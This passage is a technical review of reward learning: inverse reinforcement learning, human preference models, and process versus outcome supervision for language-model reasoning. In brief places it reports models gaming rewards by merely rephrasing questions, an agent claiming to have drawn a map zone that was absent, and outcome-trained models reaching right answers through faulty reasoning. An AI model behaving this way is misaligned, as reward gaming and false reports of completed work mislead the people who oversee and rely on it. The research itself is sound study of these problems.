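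These theorems assume that the observer knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case in which knowing them approximately is not enough. The true reward is 0 in the first of two states and 1 in the second. In the first environment, actions have no effect, so the expert picks them at random. In the second environment, one action in one state very slightly changes the odds of which state comes next. These environments formally differ enough to identify the reward. But the opposite reward, which penalizes the second state, fits both experts almost perfectly, and an observer with a limited number of demonstrations could easily settle on it. A system trained on that reward would do badly in a third environment where actions matter a lot. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments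 are.

Economists met the same problem earlier when inferring preferences from sequences of choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the economists' standard model and the entropy-based one are the same. Economists usually solve the problem by specifying the reward of one action in each state in advance. In John Rust's classic study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. The specified reward determines the value of each state, and the remaining rewards follow from the choice probabilities.

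Kang calls this a normalization and not a restriction, because for any behaviour, some reward of this form can represent it. That is right for the original environment, but the declared numbers matter once the environment changes. Suppose an observer declares that entering the hall and delivering from it are both worth 0. The short route must then be worth −4 to explain the robot's choices. If the action "long" later leads back to S, a robot with this reward will circle forever for 0 rather than deliver for −4. Under the true reward, circling is also worth 0, but the short route is worth 5. The observer can avoid this problem by declaring a real value, like the replacement cost in Rust's study, instead of choosing zero for convenience.

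### Learning a reward that survives new dynamics

Fu and colleagues tried to solve the problem with one expert in one environment. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy and a classifier against each other.

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces its own trajectories.
2. The classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. It gives each step a score $f$ and estimates the chance that the step is the expert's as $e^{f}/(e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s))$.
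3. The policy trains on a reward of $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is high for steps that look like the expert's.
4. The two repeat this until the classifier can do no better than chance.

At that point $f$ equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ for the expert's policy. This is the advantage of each action, meaning how much better or worse it is than the state's overall value. An advantage is a poor thing to carry to a new environment, because it already includes everything that used to follow from the action. AIRL therefore splits the score into a reward and a shaping term:

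$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The hope is that $h$ will absorb the shaping and leave the true reward in $g$, which depends only on the current state.

Two theorems support this design. The first assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that every pair of the environment's states is linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Then any learned state-only reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour matches the true reward up to a constant, so it leads to the right behaviour under any dynamics.

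In their second theorem, Fu and colleagues prove a converse, that a learned reward must depend only on the state if it leads to the right behaviour under all dynamics. Their proof uses a small example. From state S, action $a$ leads to A and action $b$ leads to B, and both states then lead back to S. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. A learner could instead assign 1 to action $a$ and −1 to action $b$ and get the same behaviour. But if somebody swaps the two actions' destinations, a system following the learned reward will keep choosing $a$, which now takes it to B every time it leaves S.

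In the first transfer test, a point in a maze had to get around a wall to reach a target. The wall left an opening on one side during training and on the other in the test. The point reached the target consistently only when trained with AIRL using a state-only reward. With rewards that also depended on actions, it kept taking its old path, which was now blocked.

In the second test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. GAIL, one of the methods they compared, imitates the expert without recovering a reward, so they reused its policy directly. GAN-GCL learns a reward from whole trajectories.

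| Method | Mean score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy reused | −58.8 |

With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs. With the alternatives, it didn't move forwards at all. This is good evidence that a reward can carry over where a copied policy can't, although the ant scored less than half of what it achieved with the true reward. The comparison with GAN-GCL is less informative, because that method also did badly on most tasks without any change of body. Comparing the two versions of AIRL is more informative, since the version whose reward depended on actions failed both tests.

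Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one.

### Corrections to AIRL's conditions

Cao and colleagues show with a simple counterexample that linked states are not enough. In an environment with only one action, which can lead to any state, all the states are linked, but the expert has no choices and so reveals nothing about the reward. The available actions must differ enough in their effects that no non-constant function of the state has the same expected next value whichever action the expert takes. If such a function exists, the reward can contain a potential of that shape that the expert's choices won't reveal.

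Cao and colleagues show that in deterministic environments, demonstrations can identify a state-only reward exactly when the states are linked, provided the observer accounts for the choices actually available in each state. Language models that only write text don't meet this condition. Two texts can follow from the same state only if they are identical up to the last token, so most pairs of texts are never linked, and demonstrations alone can't identify a state-only reward.

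Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different condition. If $\mathbf{P}$ is the matrix of probabilities with which the expert moves between states, and $I$ is the identity matrix, then $\mathbf{P} - I$ must have rank one less than the number of states. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this condition necessary and sufficient, and use random matrix theory to argue that large environments will nearly always meet it.

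A two-state example shows that the condition isn't sufficient. Suppose every action leads to either state with probability one half. Then $\mathbf{P} - I$ has rank 1, as required. But all actions have the same effect, so the expert is indifferent between them under any state reward, and a reward and its opposite fit equally well. The matrix averages over the expert's actions, which removes the differences between actions that would identify the reward. Cao and colleagues' condition keeps those differences and is safer to rely on.

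According to Kang's review, AIRL needs a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, a connected environment that the data cover well enough, and training that reaches the point where the classifier can't tell the expert from the policy. If any of these is missing, the shaping ambiguity returns. Real training rarely meets the last condition exactly, so the theorems explain why the maze and ant tests could work but don't guarantee that AIRL will work in the next application.

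### When the true reward depends on actions

AIRL's second theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, so it doesn't show that designers should always use state-only rewards. If the owner of the house cares how the robot does things, the true reward depends on actions. That reward still transfers perfectly to any building, because it is what the owner wants.

A state-only reward cannot explain why an expert prefers one of two actions that lead to the same state. Suppose the robot can set a cup down gently or drop it into place, the cup ends up intact in the same spot either way, and the expert nearly always sets it down gently. No state-only reward can explain that preference. Cao and colleagues give a general test for this problem, a set of equations that has a solution only if some state-only reward fits the behaviour. A designer can therefore sometimes discover from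 the data that it is wrong to restrict the reward to states.

The other failure is harder to notice. Suppose the short route crosses somebody's study and ends at the front door, while the long route ends at the back door. The expert takes the long route to avoid disturbing the person in the study. A state-only reward can fit this choice by giving the front door a lower value. If a builder later adds a public passage to the front door, a robot using this reward will avoid the passage, even though using it would disturb no one. The robot will also cross the study if that becomes a quick way to the back door.

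Data from two environments can help, because Cao and colleagues' theorem on paired observations covers rewards that depend on actions. Adding the last action to the state can also help, but then there are more rewards to identify. Both remedies need more data than one expert in one house can provide.

### What people judge when they compare clips

All the results for comparisons depend on an assumption about how judges compare clips. The standard method assumes that they compare each clip's sum of rewards, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* that people often judge instead how well the system is acting given where it started.

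They propose a model based on regret, which is how far a clip's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. In a deterministic environment, a clip's regret is the value of its first state, minus the discounted rewards in the clip, minus the discounted value of its last state. If every action in a clip is the best available, its regret is zero, even if the clip contains no reward.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a third model, the bootstrapped return. It adds to the rewards in the clip the judge's own estimate of what will follow:

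$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_t + \gamma^n \hat V(s_n)$$

The three models can differ on very short clips of the delivery robot. We assume in the figures below that the judge knows the house and that the short route always breaks the vase.

| Clip | Partial return | Regret (lower is better) | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot goes from S into the hall | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Robot delivers from the hall | 10 | 0 | 10 |
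| Robot takes the short route and breaks the vase | 5 | 4 | 5 |

A judge who goes by partial return prefers the clip of the robot breaking the vase to the clip of it walking into the hall, because the hall clip ends before anything good happens. A judge using either of the other models prefers the hall clip. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's comparisons better than partial return did. The regret model assumes that a judge knows the best course of action, which is easier to know in a small game than in a long software project.

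*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox et al., 2023) examines what happens when judges compare clips by regret but the learner assumes they use partial return. The learner then fits a function whose sum over a clip matches the clip's negative regret. This function is the advantage of each action under the best policy. For the robot, it gives 0 for entering the hall, 0 for delivering from it and −4 for the short route, the same values that STARC's standardization produced.

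In a deterministic environment, this advantage is the true reward plus potential shaping, with the value of each state as its potential. Using it as a reward therefore does little harm in the original environment, as long as the learner correctly gives the best action in each state an advantage of zero. Comparisons of equally long clips can't determine that zero point. If the learner sets it too high, the robot may learn to wait forever, as it did with the extra 2 per step. Including clips that continue past the end of the task helps, because the reward there is known to be zero.

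Knox and colleagues recommend using the function more simply, by taking the action with the highest advantage in each state. This requires no further planning because the judge has already considered the future, as Christiano asks Hugh to do.

The mistake becomes serious when the environment changes. If somebody removes the vase, the −4 stays in place, just like the fixed penalty on the action "short". A designer who believes this function is a reward will wrongly expect it to adapt.

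The bootstrapped model can separate what judges want from what they expect. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that the hall's far door is locked, and so marks down the clip in which the robot enters the hall. A learner that assumes regret and accurate beliefs must conclude that entering the hall is a bad action, but one that uses the bootstrapped return can attribute the low score to the judge's mistaken estimate of what follows. Marklund and Van Roy show that, when judges choose according to the bootstrapped return, the learner can recover a suitable reward even if the judges' beliefs are wrong.

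This works only if the comparisons are varied enough, and potential shaping again explains why. Suppose we add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward and lower the judge's estimate $\hat V(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$. The bootstrapped return of each clip then changes by $-\Phi$ of its first state. Comparisons between clips that start in different states can reveal this change, but if both clips in every comparison start in the same state, the change cancels and the learner can't distinguish what the judge wants from what the judge expects to happen.

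Comparisons used to train chatbots are of this second kind, because both answers start from the same prompt. A rater may prefer one answer about a medicine because of how it explains the risks, or because the patient seems likely to do better after reading it. The choice gives the reward model information only about the sum of the explanation's value and the expected outcome's value.

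## Whether step-by-step judgment trains better problem solvers

In mathematics and programming, nearly everyone wants a correct final answer, and a program can often check it. Experiments can therefore settle part of the dispute over rewards by testing whether a model given the same data and computing gets more answers right when its training scores every step or only the final answer. Keeping the data and computing equal is difficult because a step label usually takes more resources to produce than an answer check and carries more information.

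### Finding the mistake in a failed solution

Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution, makes its first mistake at step seven and ends with a wrong answer. A program that checks the answer gives the solution 0, and outcome training makes all ten steps less likely, including the six good ones. A judge who labels each step marks the first six correct and the seventh wrong, so training can keep those six and change the rest. Researchers call dividing credit and blame among the steps "credit assignment."

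Step labels should help most on hard problems. If only 5 per cent of a model's solutions are right, a wrong answer is expected, so checking the answer yields only about 0.29 bits of information on average (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely). If a wrong solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to fall on any of them, locating it yields another 3.3 bits.

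Outcome training can make up some of the difference by training on more solutions, since the six good steps will also appear in solutions that succeed. The credit-assignment argument is therefore a reason to expect step labels to speed up learning, but it doesn't establish that outcome training produces a worse final model.

### Eight hundred thousand human labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of the argument. A fixed model, fine-tuned from OpenAI's GPT-4, wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a demanding mathematics dataset. People labelled the steps positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the data they stopped at the first negative one. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A process reward model learned to predict these labels, while an outcome reward model learned to predict only whether the final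 answer was right.

The fixed model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. Each reward model picked the solution it scored highest, and a program checked the answer. The process model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, so a single step at 0.1 kept the whole score at or below 0.1. Lightman and colleagues also report a baseline that takes the most common answer without using a reward model, and a second test on recent American school exams and mathematics competitions.

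| Test | Process model | Outcome model | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, best of 1,860 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| Recent exams, best of 100 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |
| Calculus questions among these | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |

The process model's lead on MATH grew as it had more solutions to choose from. On the calculus questions, the outcome model did worse than taking the most common answer.

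The two models learned from different solutions, however. To save labelling effort, OpenAI mostly showed people solutions that the current process model rated highly despite their wrong answers. Only about 14 per cent of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer. The outcome model trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large that shared no solutions with the first. The 5.8-point gap therefore combines the effect of labelling steps with the effect of choosing which solutions to label. Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

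They ran a cleaner comparison with smaller models, using the large process model in place of the human labellers. They trained three sets of reward models on identical solutions. The first set got labels for each step up to the first wrong one, the second got one verdict on whether every step was right, and the third got only a check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Those trained on the single verdict also did better than those trained on the answer check, which counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

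This comparison is much more convincing, but it holds the number of solutions equal, not the cost. Lightman and colleagues argue that the costs are similar when nobody has an answer key, because a person can reject a solution only by finding a mistake in it. MATH does have an answer key. A developer with a fixed budget could buy far more answer checks than step labels, and Lightman and colleagues' own trends suggest that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. (They use this to explain why Uesato and colleagues had earlier found similar accuracy with both on grade-school problems.)

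The experiment also used the reward models only to choose among the solver's finished solutions, not to train the solver. A reward model that chooses well may still work poorly in training, because training pushes the solver toward whatever the reward model overrates.

### Making step labels out of final answers

Human labels are too expensive for most training runs. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels steps automatically. A model completes a partial solution several times, a program checks the final answers, and the share that are right becomes the score of the latest step. In the ten-step example, six of eight completions might succeed after step six but only one of eight after step seven. The score would fall from 0.75 to 0.125, which locates the mistake at step seven.

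Reinforcement learning on such scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH. These gains are measured against the same model before reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much rewarding only the final answer would have achieved.

The labels also use a lot of computing. Writing eight completions after each step of a ten-step solution takes 360 further steps, equivalent to 36 complete solutions. A fair comparison would let outcome training use 36 additional solutions too.

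The score measures the chance that one particular model succeeds from that point. A correct first step in a difficult method can score badly because the model can't finish the method, and a wrong step can score well if the model usually corrects it later. An estimate from eight completions is also rough, with a typical error of about 0.18 when the true chance is 0.5. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains its step model to predict the percentages directly, without first converting them into "right" and "wrong".

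*AutoPSV* (2024) gets step labels from an outcome model instead of from completions. It trains the model to predict, after every step, whether the final answer will be right. Squared error is smallest when the model predicts the share of solutions with the same beginning that end correctly, which is the chance of success from that point. If the prediction falls sharply in relative terms from one step to the next, the later step is labeled a mistake. Outcome data therefore already contain some information about steps, and the debate between the two kinds of supervision is partly about how best to extract it.

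### Scoring progress instead of correctness

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report in *Rewarding Progress* that early automatic step models improved on outcome models by only 1 to 2 per cent. They blame the practice of scoring each step by the chance of success after it, which mixes the quality of the step with the quality of the position it started from. If one step lowers the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.50 and another raises it from 0.20 to 0.40, the first gets the higher score even though it did harm. Setlur and colleagues instead score the change, which gives −0.05 and +0.20.

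Scoring each step by the change in the chance of success also removes a reward for stalling. If steps are scored by a strong model's chance of success instead, and that chance is 90 per cent after the question is restated, a solver that restates it ten times collects $10 \times 0.9 = 9$, while one that solves the problem in three steps collects at most 3. Setlur and colleagues found that models trained on a strong model's chance of success ended up only rephrasing the question. Changes add up to the final result minus the starting chance, as in potential shaping, so stalling adds nothing to the total.

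It matters whose chance of success the score tracks. If it is the solver's own, the standard training algorithm makes exactly the same update as it would with outcome rewards alone. A very strong model succeeds from almost anywhere, so its chance hardly moves. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a separate model of middling ability, which they call a prover. One simple prover takes the best of $K$ attempts by the solver. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$ and the best attempt is always recognizable, this prover succeeds with probability

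$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

Suppose a step raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2. With $K = 4$, the prover's chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.59, which is a clear signal. With $K = 32$, it rises from 0.97 to just under 1, so the step looks almost worthless. In the search experiments, $K = 4$ worked best for most models.

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on MATH with three of Google's Gemma 2 models. Pruning partial solutions using combined success and progress scores was over 8 per cent more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome model, and used computing 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. In reinforcement learning, adding progress scores to the outcome reward reached the same accuracy with five to six times fewer samples than the outcome reward alone, and raised final accuracy by more than 6 per cent.

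Some of the search gain comes from abandoning bad solutions early. When the 9-billion-parameter model's scorer only ranked complete solutions, the gain over an outcome model was about 4 per cent. The sample-efficiency figure compares only the reinforcement learning runs, so it leaves out the completions used to train the step scorer. The gain doesn't seem to come from copying a better model, since the best prover for the 9-billion-parameter solver in reinforcement learning was the 2-billion-parameter one. The trained solver also solved problems that the original had failed in 256 attempts.

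### When totals are enough

If step rewards help in practice, it might be because totals lack some information, or because current algorithms use totals badly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue for the second explanation. They consider a fixed set of $n$ trajectories, each with $H$ steps. Under process supervision the learner sees the reward for every step, and under outcome supervision it sees only their sum. Their learner picks the step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals. With high probability, its error in estimating the value of any policy is at most a constant times

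$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The coverage measure $C$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy produces a pair to how often the pair appears in the data. If the horizon doubles, the learner needs eight times as much data to keep the same bound. The data requirement therefore grows polynomially with the horizon, whereas many researchers had expected it to grow exponentially.

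A worse result was plausible because errors at individual steps can cancel in a total. A fitted reward might be 5 too high at one step and 5 too low at another, and a new policy might then combine steps so that the errors add up instead. Jia and colleagues' main lemma limits this buildup, and a small example shows how.

Suppose two openings, A and B, both lead to a state M, from which there are two endings, C and D. The data contain all four combinations, and the fitted totals are right for each. The errors of A and C must then cancel, and so must those of A and D, so C and D have the same error. By the same reasoning, A and B both have the opposite error. The individual steps may still be wrong, but the fitted total is also right for any new policy that passes through M. The general proof applies this argument at every step with approximate errors. It uses coverage to show that the new policy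 rarely reaches states where the data constrain the errors only loosely.

The argument depends on different trajectories reaching the same states. If a robot collects data by choosing doors at random in a building with ten junctions in a row, each with two doors to the next, it uses each door half the time. $C$ is then 2 for any fixed route, even though the robot follows that whole route only once in 1,024 runs on average. In text, the state is everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. $C$ is therefore 1,024 for a language model that makes ten such choices, and about a million for one that makes twenty. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case coverage of steps essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories.

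Worst-case guarantees for process supervision need the same coverage, so outcome supervision is still no worse by that standard. But a guarantee that requires a million times the data is little help in predicting which method works better for language models, which learn from similarities between texts that the theorem doesn't use.

"Process supervision" also has a narrower meaning in the theorem than in the experiments. In the theorem, it means seeing the true reward for each step. If only a correct answer to a mathematics problem earns a reward, the step rewards are zero until the end and add no information beyond the total. A person who marks step seven as wrong adds knowledge of mathematics that the rewards don't contain, and the theorem doesn't establish how much that knowledge helps.

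Jia and colleagues' analysis of scores based on the chance of success is closer to the experiments. They prove that using any policy's advantage (the progress each step makes under that policy) as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, while using the raw chance of success can lead to a worse one. This agrees with Setlur and colleagues' findings.

### When totals hide the clues

A learner that explores for itself faces another difficulty, because its early mistakes affect what data it collects. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a single data distribution would cover every policy the learner might consider, learning from outcome rewards takes at most about $H$ times as many episodes as the bound for a standard step-reward method.

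They then construct environments where the gap is exponential, even though each episode has two steps and the learner knows the dynamics. The learner chooses a direction $a$ in a space of $d$ dimensions and tries to match a hidden direction $v$. The product $\langle a, v\rangle$ measures how well they agree and equals 1 for a perfect match. The average rewards for the two steps are

$$R_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 + \langle a,v\rangle + \max(0, \langle a,v\rangle - b)\right], \qquad R_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 - \langle a,v\rangle\right]$$

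The threshold $b$ is high enough that the last term of $R_1$ is zero for every available direction except $v$. A learner that sees the rewards separately can tell whether its guesses are getting closer to $v$, and it can find a nearly optimal policy in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall it tolerates. When the rewards are summed, $\langle a,v\rangle$ cancels, so every wrong guess has an average total of 2/3, however close it is, and only the right guess earns more. A learner that sees only totals has to try the directions one by one, which takes a number of episodes exponential in $d$. With $d = 100$, the construction allows more than 600 million candidate directions, while $d^2$ is 10,000.

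This is consistent with the reassuring result, because each guess leads to its own state and no single dataset could cover them all. The exact cancellation is contrived, but a learner faces much the same difficulty on a hard problem with an all-or-nothing check, where nearly every attempt gets the same score and there is no hint about which came closest. Step scores help there only if someone can supply good hints.

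Chen and colleagues also show that learning a reward from outcomes first and optimizing it afterwards can fail. Suppose the true reward is 0.20 for the first step, then 0.20 for action 1 or 0.19 for action 2 in the second. A learner that has only tried action 2 has observed totals of 0.39. A reward of 0 for the first step, 0.38 for action 1 and 0.39 for action 2 fits those totals as well as the true reward does. If the learner settles on that reward, it never tries action 1, so it never corrects the error. The loss in this example is only 0.01, but more data collected the same way won't remove it. Their algorithm avoids this problem by fitting rewards and values together and favoring optimistic estimates.

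### Small models and graded steps

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K and varied only the reward. The step reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculation matched one in a reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length.

| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.73% |
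| 90% | 10% | 61.10% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.40% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.30% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.75% |

The ten-point gap between the pure rewards is far too large to come from the choice of test questions, since there were 1,319. But the step reward used worked solutions, while the answer reward used only the final number. The experiment shows that worked solutions are useful to a small model, but not that a model learns more from the same information when a developer divides it into steps. The dip at 10 per cent may mean that the two rewards conflict, as Palandye and colleagues suggest, though with one accuracy figure per mixture it could also be random variation in training.

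Agrawal and colleagues designed their fallback on step scores for a more common situation, where the developer has only final answers and an imperfect model for scoring steps. When every attempt in a group fails, training adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps and compares the sum with the group's average. They report that average accuracy on six sets of problems improved by about 20 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12 per cent for one with 7 billion.

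Agrawal and colleagues used a step model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, nearly five times the size of the smaller solver. Some of that solver's larger gain may be knowledge transferred from the step model. Adding later scores to each step's own could also favour long solutions. If every step scores 0.8, the first step gets 8 in a ten-step failure and 3.2 in a four-step failure. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising all these sums by the same amount doesn't affect training, but a step model that scores every step too high raises the sums more for long solutions.

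Adding more detailed rewards can also ruin training. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 small reward programs and tested them on a 3-billion-parameter model. With basic rewards for format and the right answer, the model scored 0.609 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The best combination of extra rewards raised this to 0.795, while five randomly chosen extra rewards reduced it to 0.047. The 0.795 is probably somewhat inflated because they ranked the rewards on the test questions, but that can't explain the drop to 0.047.

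### Data analysis, where steps have consequences

Most of these comparisons use mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) says the choice between outcome and process models is underexplored in other fields. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), Qiu, Du and colleagues tested process models on agents that analyse data by writing and running code.

Three existing reward models that judge individual steps, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, chose among solutions written by a much larger agent. One raised accuracy from 32.67 per cent with a single attempt to 40 per cent when choosing among sixteen, but none of the three beat taking the most common answer, which needs no reward model.

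Qiu and colleagues trace this to two kinds of mistake by the step models. In one case, an agent said it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map. The code ran without an error message and the file was saved, but the step model marked the step correct even though the zone wasn't there. In another, an agent guessed the name of a column in a file it hadn't yet seen and got an error message. Such errors are often a quick way to learn what a file contains, but the step models penalized them even in runs that ended with the right answer.

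Their own step model, DataPRM, can run code to inspect the agent's work, and it gives recoverable errors a separate grade. It has only 4 billion parameters and trained on just over 7,000 examples. Using it to choose among solutions improved results by 7.21 per cent on the ScienceAgentBench benchmark and 11.28 per cent on DABStep. Agents trained with its scores also outperformed agents trained on outcomes alone, reaching 78.73 per cent on DABench and 64.84 per cent on TableBench.

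These results favour judging steps in this field, but the new judge differs from the old ones in both the information it can access and how it grades. An outcome judge that could open the map would also have detected the missing zone.

### Horizon, checker and step model

Choosing between outcome rewards and step rewards is largely a trade-off between noise and bias. A reliable outcome check gives an estimate of each step's effect that is right on average but noisy, and more runs reduce the noise. A step model scores each step immediately, but if it consistently scores one kind of step wrongly, more runs won't correct the error.

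Take the earlier example of a run whose independent steps each add 1 point or nothing, but with $H$ steps instead of 40. If the step model misjudges a step's effect by $b$ points, averages of total scores become the more accurate guide after roughly

$$n = \frac{H-1}{b^2}$$

runs. With 40 steps, an error of half a point gives the same 156 runs as before, and an error of a tenth of a point gives 3,900. With 400 steps and an error of half a point, it takes about 1,600. Longer tasks therefore favour the step model, as long as its errors don't grow with the task. Cheap runs favour the outcome check.

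Success rates matter too, because GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when every attempt fails. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time solves the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds in about a third of attempts. The same model may therefore need step scores early in training and do better without them later, which is a good reason to use them as a fallback, as Agrawal and colleagues do.

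A step model's errors matter more when it is used to choose among finished solutions, because a single false alarm can cause a correct solution to be rejected. If the model wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good steps, it rejects about 18 per cent of correct ten-step solutions and 87 per cent of correct hundred-step ones. A final-answer check does not become less reliable with length in this way. When solutions are long and the final-answer check is trustworthy, it is better to use the step model to guide the search than to select the final solution.

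A developer without a trustworthy check needs a learned judge, and the data-analysis results suggest considering first what that judge can inspect. They also offer an easy test: a step model isn't ready to be used for training if it can't beat the most common answer among sixteen attempts.

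## Whether judging reasoning makes it sound

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. Someone who checks only the first answer can't tell this pupil from one who divided top and bottom by 16. Accuracy results, such as those of Lightman and colleagues, therefore can't settle which kind of supervision to prefer. Two models might get the same number of answers right while one reasons much worse, and this matters if people rely on its explanations or give it problems where its faulty reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

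### The first direct comparison

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first direct comparison of this kind on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model in two main ways on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version generated 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with correct final answers, and repeated the cycle. The other imitated full solutions written by people. People then read solutions to 200 correctly answered problems from each system and counted a solution as flawed if any step was wrong.

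Some versions also used an outcome reward model or a step reward model to choose among 96 finished solutions, to supply the training reward, or both. People produced the labels for the step model by marking the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
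| Imitation | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

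The paper's headline result is a fall in flawed reasoning from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent. The 14.0 comes from PaLM, an earlier and much larger Google model that was given only a few worked examples in its prompt, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of process supervision. The versions without a reward model are a fairer comparison. They got about the same share of answers wrong, but the reasoning of the one trained on final answers was flawed nearly twice as often. One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. The version trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

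These rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. If a step counts as wrong only when both raters say so, the flawed share is 7.9 per cent for final answers and 4.8 per cent for imitation. If one rater is enough, the shares are 31.7 and 18.0 per cent. Imitation does better either way, but the difference between 3.4 and 3.8 per cent at the bottom of the table is too small to be meaningful.

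More surprisingly, the system with the lowest rate got its reward from a model trained without step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that this reward model's scores agreed with the step labels 85 per cent of the time and with the outcome labels only 77 per cent. They suggest that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer.

Part of that gap could arise because the outcome reward model scores early steps without access to later mistakes. If a solution goes wrong at step seven, the outcome label marks step one as wrong too, but the model will tend to score step one as right, in agreement with the step label. But this wouldn't explain why choosing solutions with the outcome reward model cut flawed reasoning among right answers from 11.4 to 4.4 per cent, so the model does seem to have learned something about steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may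 be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

### What a judge learns from verdicts alone

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) tried to produce this effect deliberately in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, TIPS, trains a language model to judge solutions.

1. The judge reads a problem and a solution that another model wrote.
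2. It reasons in writing about whether the solution is right.
3. It labels every step, then gives a verdict on the final answer.
4. It gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward.

GRPO reinforces everything the judge wrote before a correct verdict, so if checking the steps helps the judge reach correct verdicts, training should make it better at checking them.

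Fan and colleagues used TIPS to train two versions of a small Qwen model on 3,200 solutions, then tested them on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step or recognize that there isn't one. The first version's score rose from 63.8 to 77.7 and the second's from 60.3 to 85.2. AutoPSV, which also extracts step scores from outcome labels but involves no written reasoning, reached only 45.3 when used to train the first version on 197,000 solutions. TIPS also improved models from the DeepSeek, Llama and SmolLM families.

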